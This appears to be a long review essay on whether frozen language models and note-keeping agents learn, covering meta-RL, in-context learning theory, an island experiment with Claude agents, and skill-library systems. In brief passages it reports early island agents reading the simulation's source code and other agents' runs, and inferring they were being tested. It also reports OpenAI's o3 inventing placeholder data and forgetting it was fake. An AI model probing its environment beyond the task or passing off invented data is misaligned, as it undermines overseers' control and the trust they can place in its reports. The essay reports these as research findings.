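Language models usually get no such training. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that even leading models are unreliable at using what happened earlier in their context. The researchers trained open models on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper. The model had three attempts at each puzzle, saw the record of its earlier attempts, and received a reward for each success, so using part of the first attempt to gather information could increase its total reward. The researchers then tested the models, with no further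 weight changes, on two games they had never played: navigating an unknown maze, and deducing a hidden sequence from feedback in Mastermind. A model with 14 billion weights trained this way did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and much better than the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Models can therefore be better or worse at learning in context, and weight training can improve this ability.

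### Context as a change to the weights

A second argument that frozen models learn comes from the mathematics of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the context into a list of numbers, or vector, for the current token (a word or piece of a word). A feedforward network then processes this vector, first multiplying it by a weight matrix.

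Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing part of the context and making a particular change to that weight matrix gives exactly the same output as leaving the context in. The change is

Δₓ*W*(*Y*) = (*W* δ*A*ₓ(*Y*)) *A*(*C*∖*Y*, *x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*C*∖*Y*, *x*)‖²

Here *x* is the current token, *C* is the whole context, *Y* is the part of it to remove, and *C*∖*Y* is what remains. *W* is the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. *A*(*C*∖*Y*, *x*) is the attention layer's output for the current token when *Y* is missing, and it must not be zero. δ*A*ₓ(*Y*) is the difference that *Y* makes to that output, *A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*C*∖*Y*, *x*). The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the double bars give a vector's length.

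The numerator is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Such a matrix has rank one, which makes it the simplest kind of nonzero change to *W*. Many other matrices would have the same effect on this token, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

For a two-dimensional example, let *W* be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The difference is (0, 1), and multiplying it by *W* gives (0, 1) again. Writing this as a column and multiplying it by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared length of (1, 0) is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing.

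With the context and the original weights, the network computes *W* times (1, 1), which is (1, 1). Without the context, the altered matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1×1 + 0×0, 1×1 + 1×0), which is also (1, 1). The rest of the feedforward network therefore receives the same numbers in both cases.

But the change is different for every token. Suppose that another token has the attention output (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The altered matrix from the first token turns (0, 1) into (0, 1), as if there had been no context. This token needs a different change, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). So the model has not acquired a single set of new weights from its context. The equivalent change can only be worked out from the context, separately for each token. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never makes these changes; it runs the original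 weights on the full context.

The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Even a page of gibberish has an equivalent weight change, so the existence of one is not evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues also show that, as the context grows token by token, the series of weight changes has the form of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. They concede that this form follows from simple algebra, since any series of changes added one after another can be written this way.

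Their experiments are better evidence. They gave a trained transformer a series of examples of a linear function and, separately, fine-tuned the same weights on the same examples. Error fell in a similar way in both cases, and the implicit weight changes from the context pointed in much the same direction as the actual changes from fine-tuning. They also prove that, for a simplified transformer with specially chosen weights, reading the examples has exactly the effect of one step of gradient descent. So reading examples in context can have much the same effect as training on them, at least for simple functions in small networks.

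In a one-block network, a single weight change fitted to as many as 100 tokens approximated the effect of the context on new tokens. The approximation improved as the number of fitted tokens grew. Writing such a change into a model would alter its weights, so the model would no longer be frozen.

In some other networks, part of the weights change during use. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) reviews such networks. Their "fast weights" are a matrix that the network rewrites as each input arrives, while the parameters that control the rewriting stay fixed after training. The matrix acts as short-term memory, whereas an ordinary transformer keeps a growing list of vectors computed from its context. Whether a network's weights are frozen therefore depends partly on which of its numbers one calls weights, and it is more useful to know what information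 those numbers hold and for how long.

### The same function with a different input

The opposing argument is that adaptation within a context is not learning, because a frozen model remains the same function throughout a session. An agent does better on its tenth attempt than on its first because the function has received a different input, just as a calculator gives different answers to 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 without learning anything in between.

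This argument rules out too much. If being a fixed function of experience meant not learning, the robot arm wouldn't learn either, because its training program always produces the same behaviour from the same starting weights, random numbers and record of experience. The arm counts as a learner because people draw the boundary around its policy, which changes, and leave out the training program. A language-model agent also changes if the boundary includes its context.

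The more informative dispute is about where the new ability comes from. A bilingual person who overhears a few words of Spanish will switch to Spanish, but hasn't learned it from those words. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed a model whose training data is a mixture of many tasks. They proved under mild assumptions that a modest number of examples is enough for it to perform one of those tasks, and concluded that the examples likewise serve more to identify the task than to teach it.

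Small transformers can adapt within a context either by recognizing a pattern memorized in training or by estimating the pattern from the context itself. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-block networks to predict sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A table of probabilities generated each sequence, and the researchers varied the number of tables in the training data. With few tables, the network memorized them all and used the context to identify which one had generated the sequence. With many, it estimated the probabilities from what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, so it could also predict sequences from tables it had never encountered. With an intermediate number, it first learned to estimate, then switched to memorizing as training continued.

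Both kinds of network predict better as the context grows, so improvement alone doesn't distinguish them. They behave differently only when the task is new. The estimating network acquires the probabilities for this particular sequence from its context; its weights contain the method for estimating them but not the probabilities themselves.

Models have more difficulty with functions further from their training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, gave a GPT-2 model examples of mathematical functions unlike those it had trained on. The model tended to pick the familiar function that best fitted the examples. They argue that earlier signs of models learning new tasks in context appeared only when the data resembled the training data, so they may not be evidence of that ability.

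de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, puts the question directly. He starts from a standard definition in computer science, under which a system has learned a task if, after seeing examples, it will probably make few errors on new cases, even when these come from a different distribution. The definition sets no conditions on how the system stores what it has learned or for how long, so in-context learning can qualify in principle. How well it does in practice is a matter for experiment.

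He tested four language models on nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains a certain pattern, whether one string is another reversed, or whether a list of moves leads through a maze. The symbols carried little or no ordinary meaning, so the models would have to rely on the examples. The models clearly got something from the examples, since accuracy generally rose with the number given. It was best at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually put in a prompt. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference.

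Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On one maze task, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with a hundred. But guessing should give about 50%, because the task was a yes-or-no question. Prompts with two examples and no instructions often led to answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors, so part of the rise came from learning the format.

The results also varied widely between similar tasks. The models averaged 94% on finding the pattern, close to the 95% ceiling de Wynter set by mislabelling some cases. They averaged 63% on judging complete routes through a maze. Accuracy fell as the test cases differed more from the examples, particularly when the prompt had the model reason step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and none was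 a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). He expects reasoning models to do better, though still unevenly.

### Learning from success and failure

In de Wynter's tests, the model received correct answers that someone else had prepared, which is more like teaching than practice. An autotelic agent has to learn from its own attempts, many of which fail. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report that language models can do this. The model received a numerical score after each response, then tried again with all its earlier responses and scores in the context. Its responses improved as this record grew, even when the model did the scoring itself. Song and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning while the model is in use.

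Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether the scores contributed to the improvement. They too found that a model improved as its earlier attempts accumulated, both on programming problems and in a text-based simulation of school science. The improvement was nearly the same when they reversed the scores so that the best attempts had the worst ones, replaced them with random numbers, or left them out.

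In a further test, the researchers gave six models five earlier attempts at each programming problem and changed only the scores. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better with the attempts than without them. In another 133, the model improved, but it did at least as well with one or both kinds of false scores, random and swapped. True scores beat both kinds in only the remaining 14 combinations (3.9%).

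The model mainly imitated the attempts it was shown. With no record in its context, 16% of its programs happened to match one of the ten tracked attempts, and showing it those attempts raised this to 34%. It reproduced even the worst attempt more often after seeing it with its low score attached. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the overall match rate only to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different barely lowered it. An attempt's position in the record mattered more than its score. Moving the best attempt to the end increased how often the model repeated it from 3% to 13%.

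The attempts did have to be at the same task. In one set of programming problems, the model passed about 24% of the tests after seeing its own earlier attempts, whether or not their lines were shuffled, but only 12% after seeing attempts at a different problem. So experience of the task made a difference, but information about which attempts had worked made very little. This is a serious gap for an autotelic agent, which in the classic loop judges its own success in order to change its behaviour. Here the model would barely use that judgement, even with it in the context.

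Kwon and colleagues tested only small and mid-range models that read their raw attempts, not systems that first turn those attempts into written lessons, and they don't claim that their finding holds for all models or all ways of keeping a record. Earlier research that Dherin and colleagues review suggests that larger models are more affected by whether the labels in their context are right. Some models also clearly learn from results. The lever-playing network's performance fell to chance without its rewards. Gemini found nearly all the potion recipes when its only feedback on each attempt was a full or an empty flask, and it could hardly have done so by imitating its attempts regardless of how they turned out. GPT-5.4 repeated the same ingredients whether they worked or not, which is more like the behavior of the models in Kwon and colleagues' study.

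### Three demands on the word

People who disagree about whether adaptation within a context is learning often use different criteria for learning. They may require that performance improves, that experience causes the improvement, or that the improvement lasts.

Adaptation within a session can meet the requirement for better performance. Gemini's recipes and the maze and Mastermind games are clear examples, though performance on many programming problems didn't improve.

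An experimenter can check whether experience causes the improvement by clearing the context, or replacing the record with one from another task, and seeing whether the improvement goes away. By this test, adaptation within a session often meets the second demand as well. A stricter version of the demand would require the agent to learn specifically from its successes and failures. Networks trained to do this meet the stricter version, as do some language models in some tasks, but many ordinary language models seem to gain mostly from having relevant text to copy. In principle, what an agent finds out about its own successes could also affect which goals it picks next.

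Whether the improvement counts as lasting depends on how long it must persist. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019) describes fixed-weight networks that learn a new pattern by imitating a teacher and keep producing it after the teacher's feedback stops. A language model can likewise keep using a recipe for as long as the record stays in its context. That may not be long. Lin and colleagues limited their models to three attempts per puzzle partly because their contexts held only about 32,000 tokens.

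A frozen agent's improvement within a session is lost when the session ends. Meta-learning researchers still call such improvement learning. Hochreiter and colleagues did so even though they reset their network's activity before every new function. The robot arm met a higher standard, because it still retained what it learned in one episode thousands of episodes later. If a frozen agent's competence at some goal rises from 0.30 to 0.50 during every session, its learning progress is 0.20 when measured within a session, but zero when measured from the start of one session to the start of the next, unless something such as a file of notes preserves the gain.

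## Do notes that outlast a session amount to learning?

Notes can carry what a frozen agent finds out into later sessions, but they may not make the agent better at reaching goals. *Is this machine playing?*, which Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT published in October 2026, tests whether they do. The researchers left frozen agents alone on a simulated island with no task, let them keep notes, and then gave them goals they hadn't been preparing for.

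### Thirty hours on an island

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a programming assistant. Cloos and colleagues gave each one a body on an island about 110 metres across, with platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The researchers deliberately put the top of the tallest platform, the Spire, just out of reach (Wright, 2026, *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*). They also hid a way to get more cubes. Throwing the rock hard enough produces up to eight new ones at a time.

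The agents read about the island only as text, in a list of every object with its position, size and orientation. They acted through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of the island. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island to its starting state, but kept the agent's files. One file was a log of events (episodic memory), which the agent was instructed to add to but never rewrite. Another held knowledge and techniques (semantic memory), which the agent could revise freely. The agents also wrote small programs, such as one that laid out cubes in the shape of a Christmas tree.

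At the start of each session, the program loaded the whole knowledge file into the context, along with a one-line summary of each logged event. The notes therefore changed the starting context *c*₀, while the weights *θ* stayed the same. Because the file loaded automatically, the agent didn't have to find the right note at the right time. This works only while the file is short enough to load, and the files grew steadily because the agents rarely deleted anything.

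Each session opened with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Five minutes before each reset, it prompted the agent to update its files. The blank knowledge file came with about a page of advice, such as organizing notes by topic, separating tested facts from guesses, and rewriting anything that turned out to be false. The Qwen agent that wrote calculators and leap-year checkers often failed to save what it needed, but it had a weaker model and much less help with its notes than these agents did.

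The hourly resets were partly a practical fix, because agents in longer sessions became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers also had to seal the agents off from the rest of the computer. In early runs without this precaution, some agents read the island's source code or came across other agents' runs, and some worked out from the folders around them that they were in an experiment.

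### What the agents did

In its first hour, agent 9 decided to climb the Spire and failed. About an hour later, it found that it could place the rock, although it had recorded the opposite as a fact in its notes. It carried the rock up to the platform below the Spire, jumped from the rock and fell short. It then stacked two cubes on the rock, jumped again and landed on top. Its notes on the route eventually had ten numbered steps with coordinates, which is close to a stored policy for one goal. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30.

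In hour 6, Agent 1 threw a cube straight up during a jump, expecting it to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32. The same throw from a standing position had reached 19.55. The agent guessed that the cube had picked up some of the agent's own upward speed. If so, a cube thrown on the way down should peak lower than one thrown from standing, even though it started higher up. The agent tested this, and the cube reached only 16.27.

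The island's code sets the velocity of a thrown object as

**v** = *s* **d** + 6**u** + 0.35**b**

where *s* is the chosen speed (at most 10), **d** is the direction of the throw, **u** points straight up, and **b** is the velocity of the agent's body. A standing throw straight up at full speed leaves at 10 + 6 = 16. If the body is rising at a speed of 10, the cube leaves at 19.5 and rises almost half as far again, because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

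The agent had found the last term but hadn't measured the 0.35. The researchers hadn't known about the term, because a coding model had added it when writing the island's code. Six of the thirteen agents found and tested the effect, in hours ranging from 5 to 23.

Agent 12 spent most of its time drawing. In each of 25 consecutive sessions it arranged the cubes into a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or an hourglass. It looked through the list of earlier figures in its notes and chose one that wasn't on it. The notes changed which goals the agent picked, even though every session began on an identical island.

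Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four signatures of play, which they take from classic studies of people and animals. The agents made up unnecessary rules, as when agent 1 hopped around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground. They returned to old activities in new forms. They also used make-believe, treating the ring as a basketball hoop and cubes as bowling pins. Wright reports that after agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the sea, it built what the researchers call a memorial out of four blocks and stood in the middle of it for the rest of the session. Finally, the agents seemed to pursue goals for their own sake. Agent 1 walked through some scattered blocks because the next reset would remove them.

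The signatures concern behaviour and leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist whose criteria for play the researchers use, agrees that the agents meet some of the criteria. In an interview that RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026) reprints in Chinese, Cloos concedes that it could all be role-play but says that the play also helps the agents learn. Whether the play is genuine doesn't matter much for the link between goals and learning, because an agent that is only role-playing an explorer still finds out how high a cube will fly.

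Agents built on other models did less. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 spent thirty hours on the island with the same instructions. Only one GPT agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT agents spent more of their time resting or editing their files than the Claude agents did. A language model searching the records for episodes of play found about 38 per Claude agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per GPT agent. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, also showed all four signatures over ten hours, but Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku.

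### Goals they had not chosen

After the thirty hours, each of the thirteen Opus agents had one hour on a fresh island for each of four assigned goals. Thirteen other agents attempted the same goals with the same model and instructions, but their memory files held only the blank templates.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents with blank files |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
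| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Every agent managed more than 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. Anyone who built a third must have found a way to make more cubes, so the first test largely measures whether an agent knew about throwing the rock or could discover it within the hour.

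One agent with blank files did discover it. It finished two towers, concluded that this was the maximum, and went on exploring because the program kept prompting it to continue. Then it noticed a new cube. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and they did. One of its towers fell twice, the first time because of its throws, but the agent rebuilt it each time and ended up with five towers. In this case, notes would mainly have saved time. The same may be true of the tallest tower, since an agent can probably learn all it needs about stacking within the hour.

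Of the agents without notes, 15% built more than two towers, compared with 62% of those with notes. So the agents with notes made progress between sessions, unlike frozen agents without memory. The researchers tested different agents before and after, but all of them started out identical.

The experiment doesn't show when the agents made this progress. Agent 9 found the trick with the rock in hour 3 and spent most of its time from hour 15 on laying out patterns, so half of its stay may have added little to its scores. But three of the six agents that discovered how to throw higher did so only after hour 10.

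### Erasing one technique

The two groups differed only in their memory files, so any real difference in their average scores must come from those files. But the comparison doesn't show what in the files caused it. Thirty hours of notes make a long, enthusiastic document, and its length and tone might help by making the model more persistent or confident, whatever facts it contains.

To find out, Cloos and colleagues edited the memories of three agents. They erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from both files and left the rest unchanged. Then they ran the original and edited versions of each agent five times on each of the four goals.

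After Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, its average number of five-block towers fell from six to two, which is what the original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change. This suggests that the notes didn't work mainly by encouraging the model, because the edit removed one ability while leaving nearly all of the encouragement in place.

Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing during a jump, and its time to get a block onto the Spire in the throwing test rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it did better than before when the goal was to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire. The researchers think this is because, without the throwing technique, it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. So a technique that works for one goal can do harm if the agent uses it for the wrong one.

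The edit to agent 7 removed from its notes the false belief that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The agent built taller towers without this belief. Since this edit improved performance, the other two similar edits are unlikely to have lowered scores just by disrupting the files.

Together, the comparison and the edits meet all three criteria people set for learning. The agents with notes did better on three of the four goals, the edits show that some of their performance came from particular things they had found out, and that knowledge outlasted the session in which they found it. The agent system, which includes the files, has learned, although the model has not. An agent whose files are blank has to start again, but that doesn't count against the system having learned, because the robot arm would also have to start again if someone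 reset its weights.

The edits show that agent 2 needed its notes on the rock to build so many towers, but not that those notes would have been enough on their own. To test that, the researchers could add the same few lines to a blank file and see whether a new agent builds as many.

### Weak points in the evidence

The samples are small. If notes made no difference, a gap as large as 8 of 13 against 2 of 13, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The evidence from the throwing test is weaker. More than half of the agents with blank files failed, and if that means seven, the minimum, the same calculation gives about 23%. However, this calculation counts only failures, while the researchers' score also took speed into account.

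The researchers selected only three agents for the edits. Five runs of an edited agent show how reliably that one set of notes works, but not how often other agents would write equally useful notes. Three edits and four goals gave twelve comparisons, so we would expect about 0.6 results below the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers describe four changes, three of them in the direction the notes would lead one to expect. The fourth, agent 1's better score at getting objects onto the Spire, was more surprising, and the researchers explained it afterwards.

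Another concern is the persona file, SOUL.md, which includes the line "You are naturally curious" and describes the agent as easily bored. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, similarly says in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) that, judging by behaviour alone, the models may be "trying to abide by the prompt, trying to imitate humans". RFID世界网 reports that the agents often stood idle until the program prompted them to continue.

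Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude agents without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. The GPT and Kimi agents did much less even though they had the persona file. So the file doesn't seem necessary for varied activity, and it isn't sufficient. But the five agents still had the memory templates, which include advice on recording techniques. The researchers also ran the four tests only on the main group of Opus agents, so it is unknown whether agents without the persona file, or on other models, would end up with equally useful notes.

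The researchers also wrote the test goals, as a fair test requires, but all four involve stacking cubes or reaching the Spire, and one rewards a trick that the researchers had planted. The tests did not measure anything that agent 12 had practised in its 25 sessions of drawing. They also did not measure whether agents got better at the goals they had chosen for themselves, which is what a classic autotelic agent does. The evidence on this is anecdotal, such as agent 9's second attempt on the Spire.

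The descriptions of what the agents did depend on the judgement of language models. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the agents' activities into a fixed list of categories, and the agents ran on the same model. For the overview of activities, it read only the agents' notes, so an agent that wrote little would appear to have done little. Some of these labels can be checked against the island's records, which confirm that all eight agents whose notes mention climbing the Spire had climbed it. The test scores are more reliable because they are based on block counts and measured times.

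A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison group that spent thirty hours on assigned tasks. The robot arm experiment compared agents that followed learning progress with agents that chose goals at random, which measured how much the choice of goals added. The island experiment compares thirty hours of experience with none. It shows that self-chosen activity can produce lasting gains, but not that choosing the activity contributed to them. Agents working through a random list of tasks with the same files might have learned as much, or more. Norelli, quoted in *Media Monitor*, describes the missing piece in AI as a machine that can learn by itself, without outside demonstrations or rewards. These agents had neither, but they did have considerable help from a persona, a page of advice on taking notes and a world with something to discover.

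### Mistakes that last

Agent 12 never got onto a raised platform, in its thirty hours or in the tests afterwards. In its knowledge file, it recorded the height of a jump as about 0.02 metres and described jumping as "useless for climbing real obstacles". Agent 9, in the same kind of body, recorded its feet rising by more than six metres. Agent 12 may have read its position before the jump had properly begun, though that is only a guess.

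It marked the claim as "verified", which the template defines as tested and safe to trust. Later it turned the claim into advice: "Climbing is a dead end" and "Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas" (the platforms). The agent read this at the start of every new session. An agent that follows this advice doesn't try to climb, so it gets no evidence that it can and doesn't correct the note.

Here the link between goals and learning worked against agent 12. Its beliefs determined which goals it chose, and those goals determined what it experienced. The robot arm was partly protected because it spread a share of its choices evenly across goals and so kept retrying ones that seemed hopeless, but nothing made agent 12 try climbing again.

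The file layout may have made it harder for the agent to doubt old notes. Under the template, the agent records what is true now, without dates or any account of how its understanding changed. That keeps the file short, but in a later session the agent sees only the conclusion and can't tell how many measurements support it or how careful they were. The details might be in the event log, but the program loads only one-line summaries of it.

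Some agents did correct their notes. Agent 10 thought it had learned to juggle two cubes and had completed ten cycles in a row. It recorded the achievement in both files and built a monument to it. Later in the same hour it tried fifty cycles and finished them in 2.4 seconds. Since a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, the agent realized that it had mostly been grabbing each cube again just after letting go. It cancelled the record, added a longer pause and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. It then rewrote the technique in its knowledge file and added a correction to the log, where the original claim remains.

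Agent 1 found an error in its notes without a failure to prompt it. It had decided to do nothing for a while and watch the simulation's clock. The clock ticked about 62 times a second, but the agent had recorded 600. This led it to check other measurements it had marked as verified, and it also corrected its recorded jump height.

Agent 10 could discover its mistake because it kept juggling. Agent 12's note, and agent 7's note against placing cubes, discouraged the actions that would have proved them wrong. Mistakes of this kind probably last longer, though a handful of cases can't establish that. Agent 9 was an exception, because it noted that the rock couldn't be placed but happened to try again at a different height.

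The project's web page, also called *Is this machine playing?*, describes one such mistake, a false belief about placing blocks that cut the number of towers an agent built by a factor of about ten. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review of a project in which several agents work on shared goals, reports a similar problem with OpenAI's o3, which habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and then forgot that the data was fake.

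Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share what they find, since different agents tend to make different mistakes. The other twelve agents all recorded the jumping technique that agent 12 lacked, so any of their files could have corrected it. Sharing could also spread mistakes, especially if agents trust each other's "verified" labels as readily as their own. The edit to agent 7 showed that a false note is easy to remove once someone has identified it, but the people who made that edit knew how the island worked because they had built it.

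## Do skill libraries and self-made practice tasks restore the link?

On the island, notes went into the file untested, so agent 12 kept its false belief about jumping for thirty hours. In some other systems, a frozen model sets itself practice tasks, attempts them and saves only the procedures that worked. This is close to the classic autotelic loop, with a file in place of a trainable policy.

### Voyager

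*VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4, with frozen weights, to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools. The model starts each round by proposing a task. Its prompt includes the agent's inventory, its surroundings, the tasks it has completed or failed, and an instruction to choose something that isn't too hard for the agent at that point. The researchers set the overall aim, which is to "discover as many diverse things as possible".

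The model then writes a program for the task and the game runs it. If the task is to craft a stone shovel and the agent is short of sticks, the game reports the shortage and the model adds a step to make some. Another copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent completed the task. If it did, the program goes into a skill library under a description of what it does. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. For each new task, a search puts the five most relevant programs into the model's context, and new programs can build on old ones.

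In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as other language-model agents that the researchers had adapted to the game, and it made its first wooden tool 15.3 times as fast. The library contributed much less than these overall gains, based on the average number of rounds Voyager took with and without it.

| | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
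| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (one run of three) | Never |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

The library made no clear difference for the simplest tools. It helped more later, when the agent without it tended to stop finding new items. It also helped when the researchers moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and assigned it four new tasks. The agent without a library still nearly always succeeded at these tasks, but more slowly, which suggests that GPT-4 already had much of the competence. These averages are rough because each condition had only three runs.

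The choice of tasks mattered more. When the researchers replaced the model's proposals with random ones, the agent found 93% fewer items, because it often got tasks that were too hard for that stage of the game. When they removed the success check, it found 73% fewer.

Voyager also depended on its model and prompts. Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, reran it with GPT-4o, changing the prompts as little as possible, and it took 11 rounds instead of 6 to make a wooden pickaxe. In a separate test of building structures, their version's success check passed 20 of 50 attempts, but only 18 had succeeded. In normal play, a program that wrongly passes the check goes into the library.

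### Libraries that nobody uses

A skill library can grow even when the agent rarely reuses what it stores. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems for mathematics. LEGO-Prover, which writes computer-checked proofs, had stored over 20,000 lemmas (small proved results) for use in later proofs. In the published logs of its successful attempts, only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and it appeared in two. TroVE, which stores Python functions, was tested on 3,201 questions and reused a stored function in only three correct answers.

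LEGO-Prover and TroVE were both reported to be more accurate than their competitors, but reuse can't explain much of that difference. When the researchers stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems, it solved only one fewer problem in a sample of twelve. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects they tested.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a follow-up, traces LEGO-Prover's advantage to extra computing. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computing as one by a simpler method without a library. With GPT-4o on a tenth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.2% and the simpler method 25.0% when both had the same number of attempts. LEGO-Prover solved 22.2% when limited to the same amount of computing as the simpler method.

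Mathematics may suit skill libraries poorly. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions they gave TroVE were too varied for stored functions to be much use, whereas in Minecraft nearly every advanced tool depends on simpler ones. *Skill-Pro* (2026) reports that its agents reused stored skills more than agents with other kinds of memory did, including on new tasks and with other models. Reuse also varied with the model in *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), where GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o accumulated narrow skills that it seldom used.

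A large library can also do harm. In one case described in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), researchers started with skills that had each helped an agent and expanded the collection to 202 skills. The success rate fell by 21 percentage points. According to the review, this is not an estimate of what usually happens.

### Skills written without practice

A model can also write down a procedure it has never tried. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three agents do this for 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and software. Each agent could inspect a task and write instructions for it but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those instructions.

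All three agents did worse with their own instructions than with none. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 43.0% to 34.9%, GPT-5.5 from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.0% to 24.5%. Instructions based on human expertise raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. (Earlier results from the same benchmark, which the survey *SoK* (2026) cites, put the average loss from self-written skills at only 1.3 points.)

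The content of the instructions explains only part of the loss. Li and colleagues examined twelve runs by the GPT and Gemini agents, and in ten of them the agent never opened its instructions. In some other runs, the instructions contained mistakes, stated confidently, that the agent followed without question.

Rewriting without practice can make good instructions worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve expert-written skills thirty times without trying any task. Success on SkillsBench fell by an average of 14.6 points, and about half of the drop came after the first rewrite.

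To see what the models had removed, the researchers also had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. The expert's points that appeared in all ten remained after the thirty rewrites 84.2% of the time, compared with 23.1% for points that appeared in none. The rewrites therefore drifted towards what each model would have written anyway. A frozen model has little to gain from a file that repeats what its weights already hold, so useful additions have to come from elsewhere, such as an expert or the results of trying things.

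Models write better skills when they get some feedback, though still well short of what human experts write. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, compared four ways for models to write skills, and the best closed about 45% of the gap between having no skill and having a human-written one. Repeated rounds helped when a teacher answered the agent's questions, but not when the agent only reviewed its own attempts. All four methods beat having no skill, unlike in SkillsBench. This may be because the researchers picked tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill, so bad advice could rarely make the results worse.

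### Daedalus, step by step

In *Daedalus* (October 2026), Edy, Conti and colleagues test a piece of advice by checking whether the agent succeeds with it. They tried their system on three benchmarks, including AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, such as music, payments and to-do lists, where an agent does errands by writing code. The system practises there before it receives any assigned errands.

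One model first surveys the apps and decides how to spread the practice among them. In each session, an explorer looks through the apps, invents an errand, completes it to make sure it is possible, and writes down the conditions for success. The errand and its conditions together form a goal in the classic sense. A solver running on a smaller model then attempts the errand, and a language-model judge compares the record of the attempt with the conditions.

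When the solver fails, another model, the extractor, reads the record and writes a rule. It isn't told which condition the solver missed, and this discourages it from writing a fix that works only for this errand. The solver starts again with the rule in its context, and the extractor revises the rule after each further failure. The system keeps the rule once the solver has succeeded three times in a row. The errand counts as too easy if the solver succeeds three times without failing, and too hard if it fails eight times in total. In either case the explorer revises the errand, up to five times.

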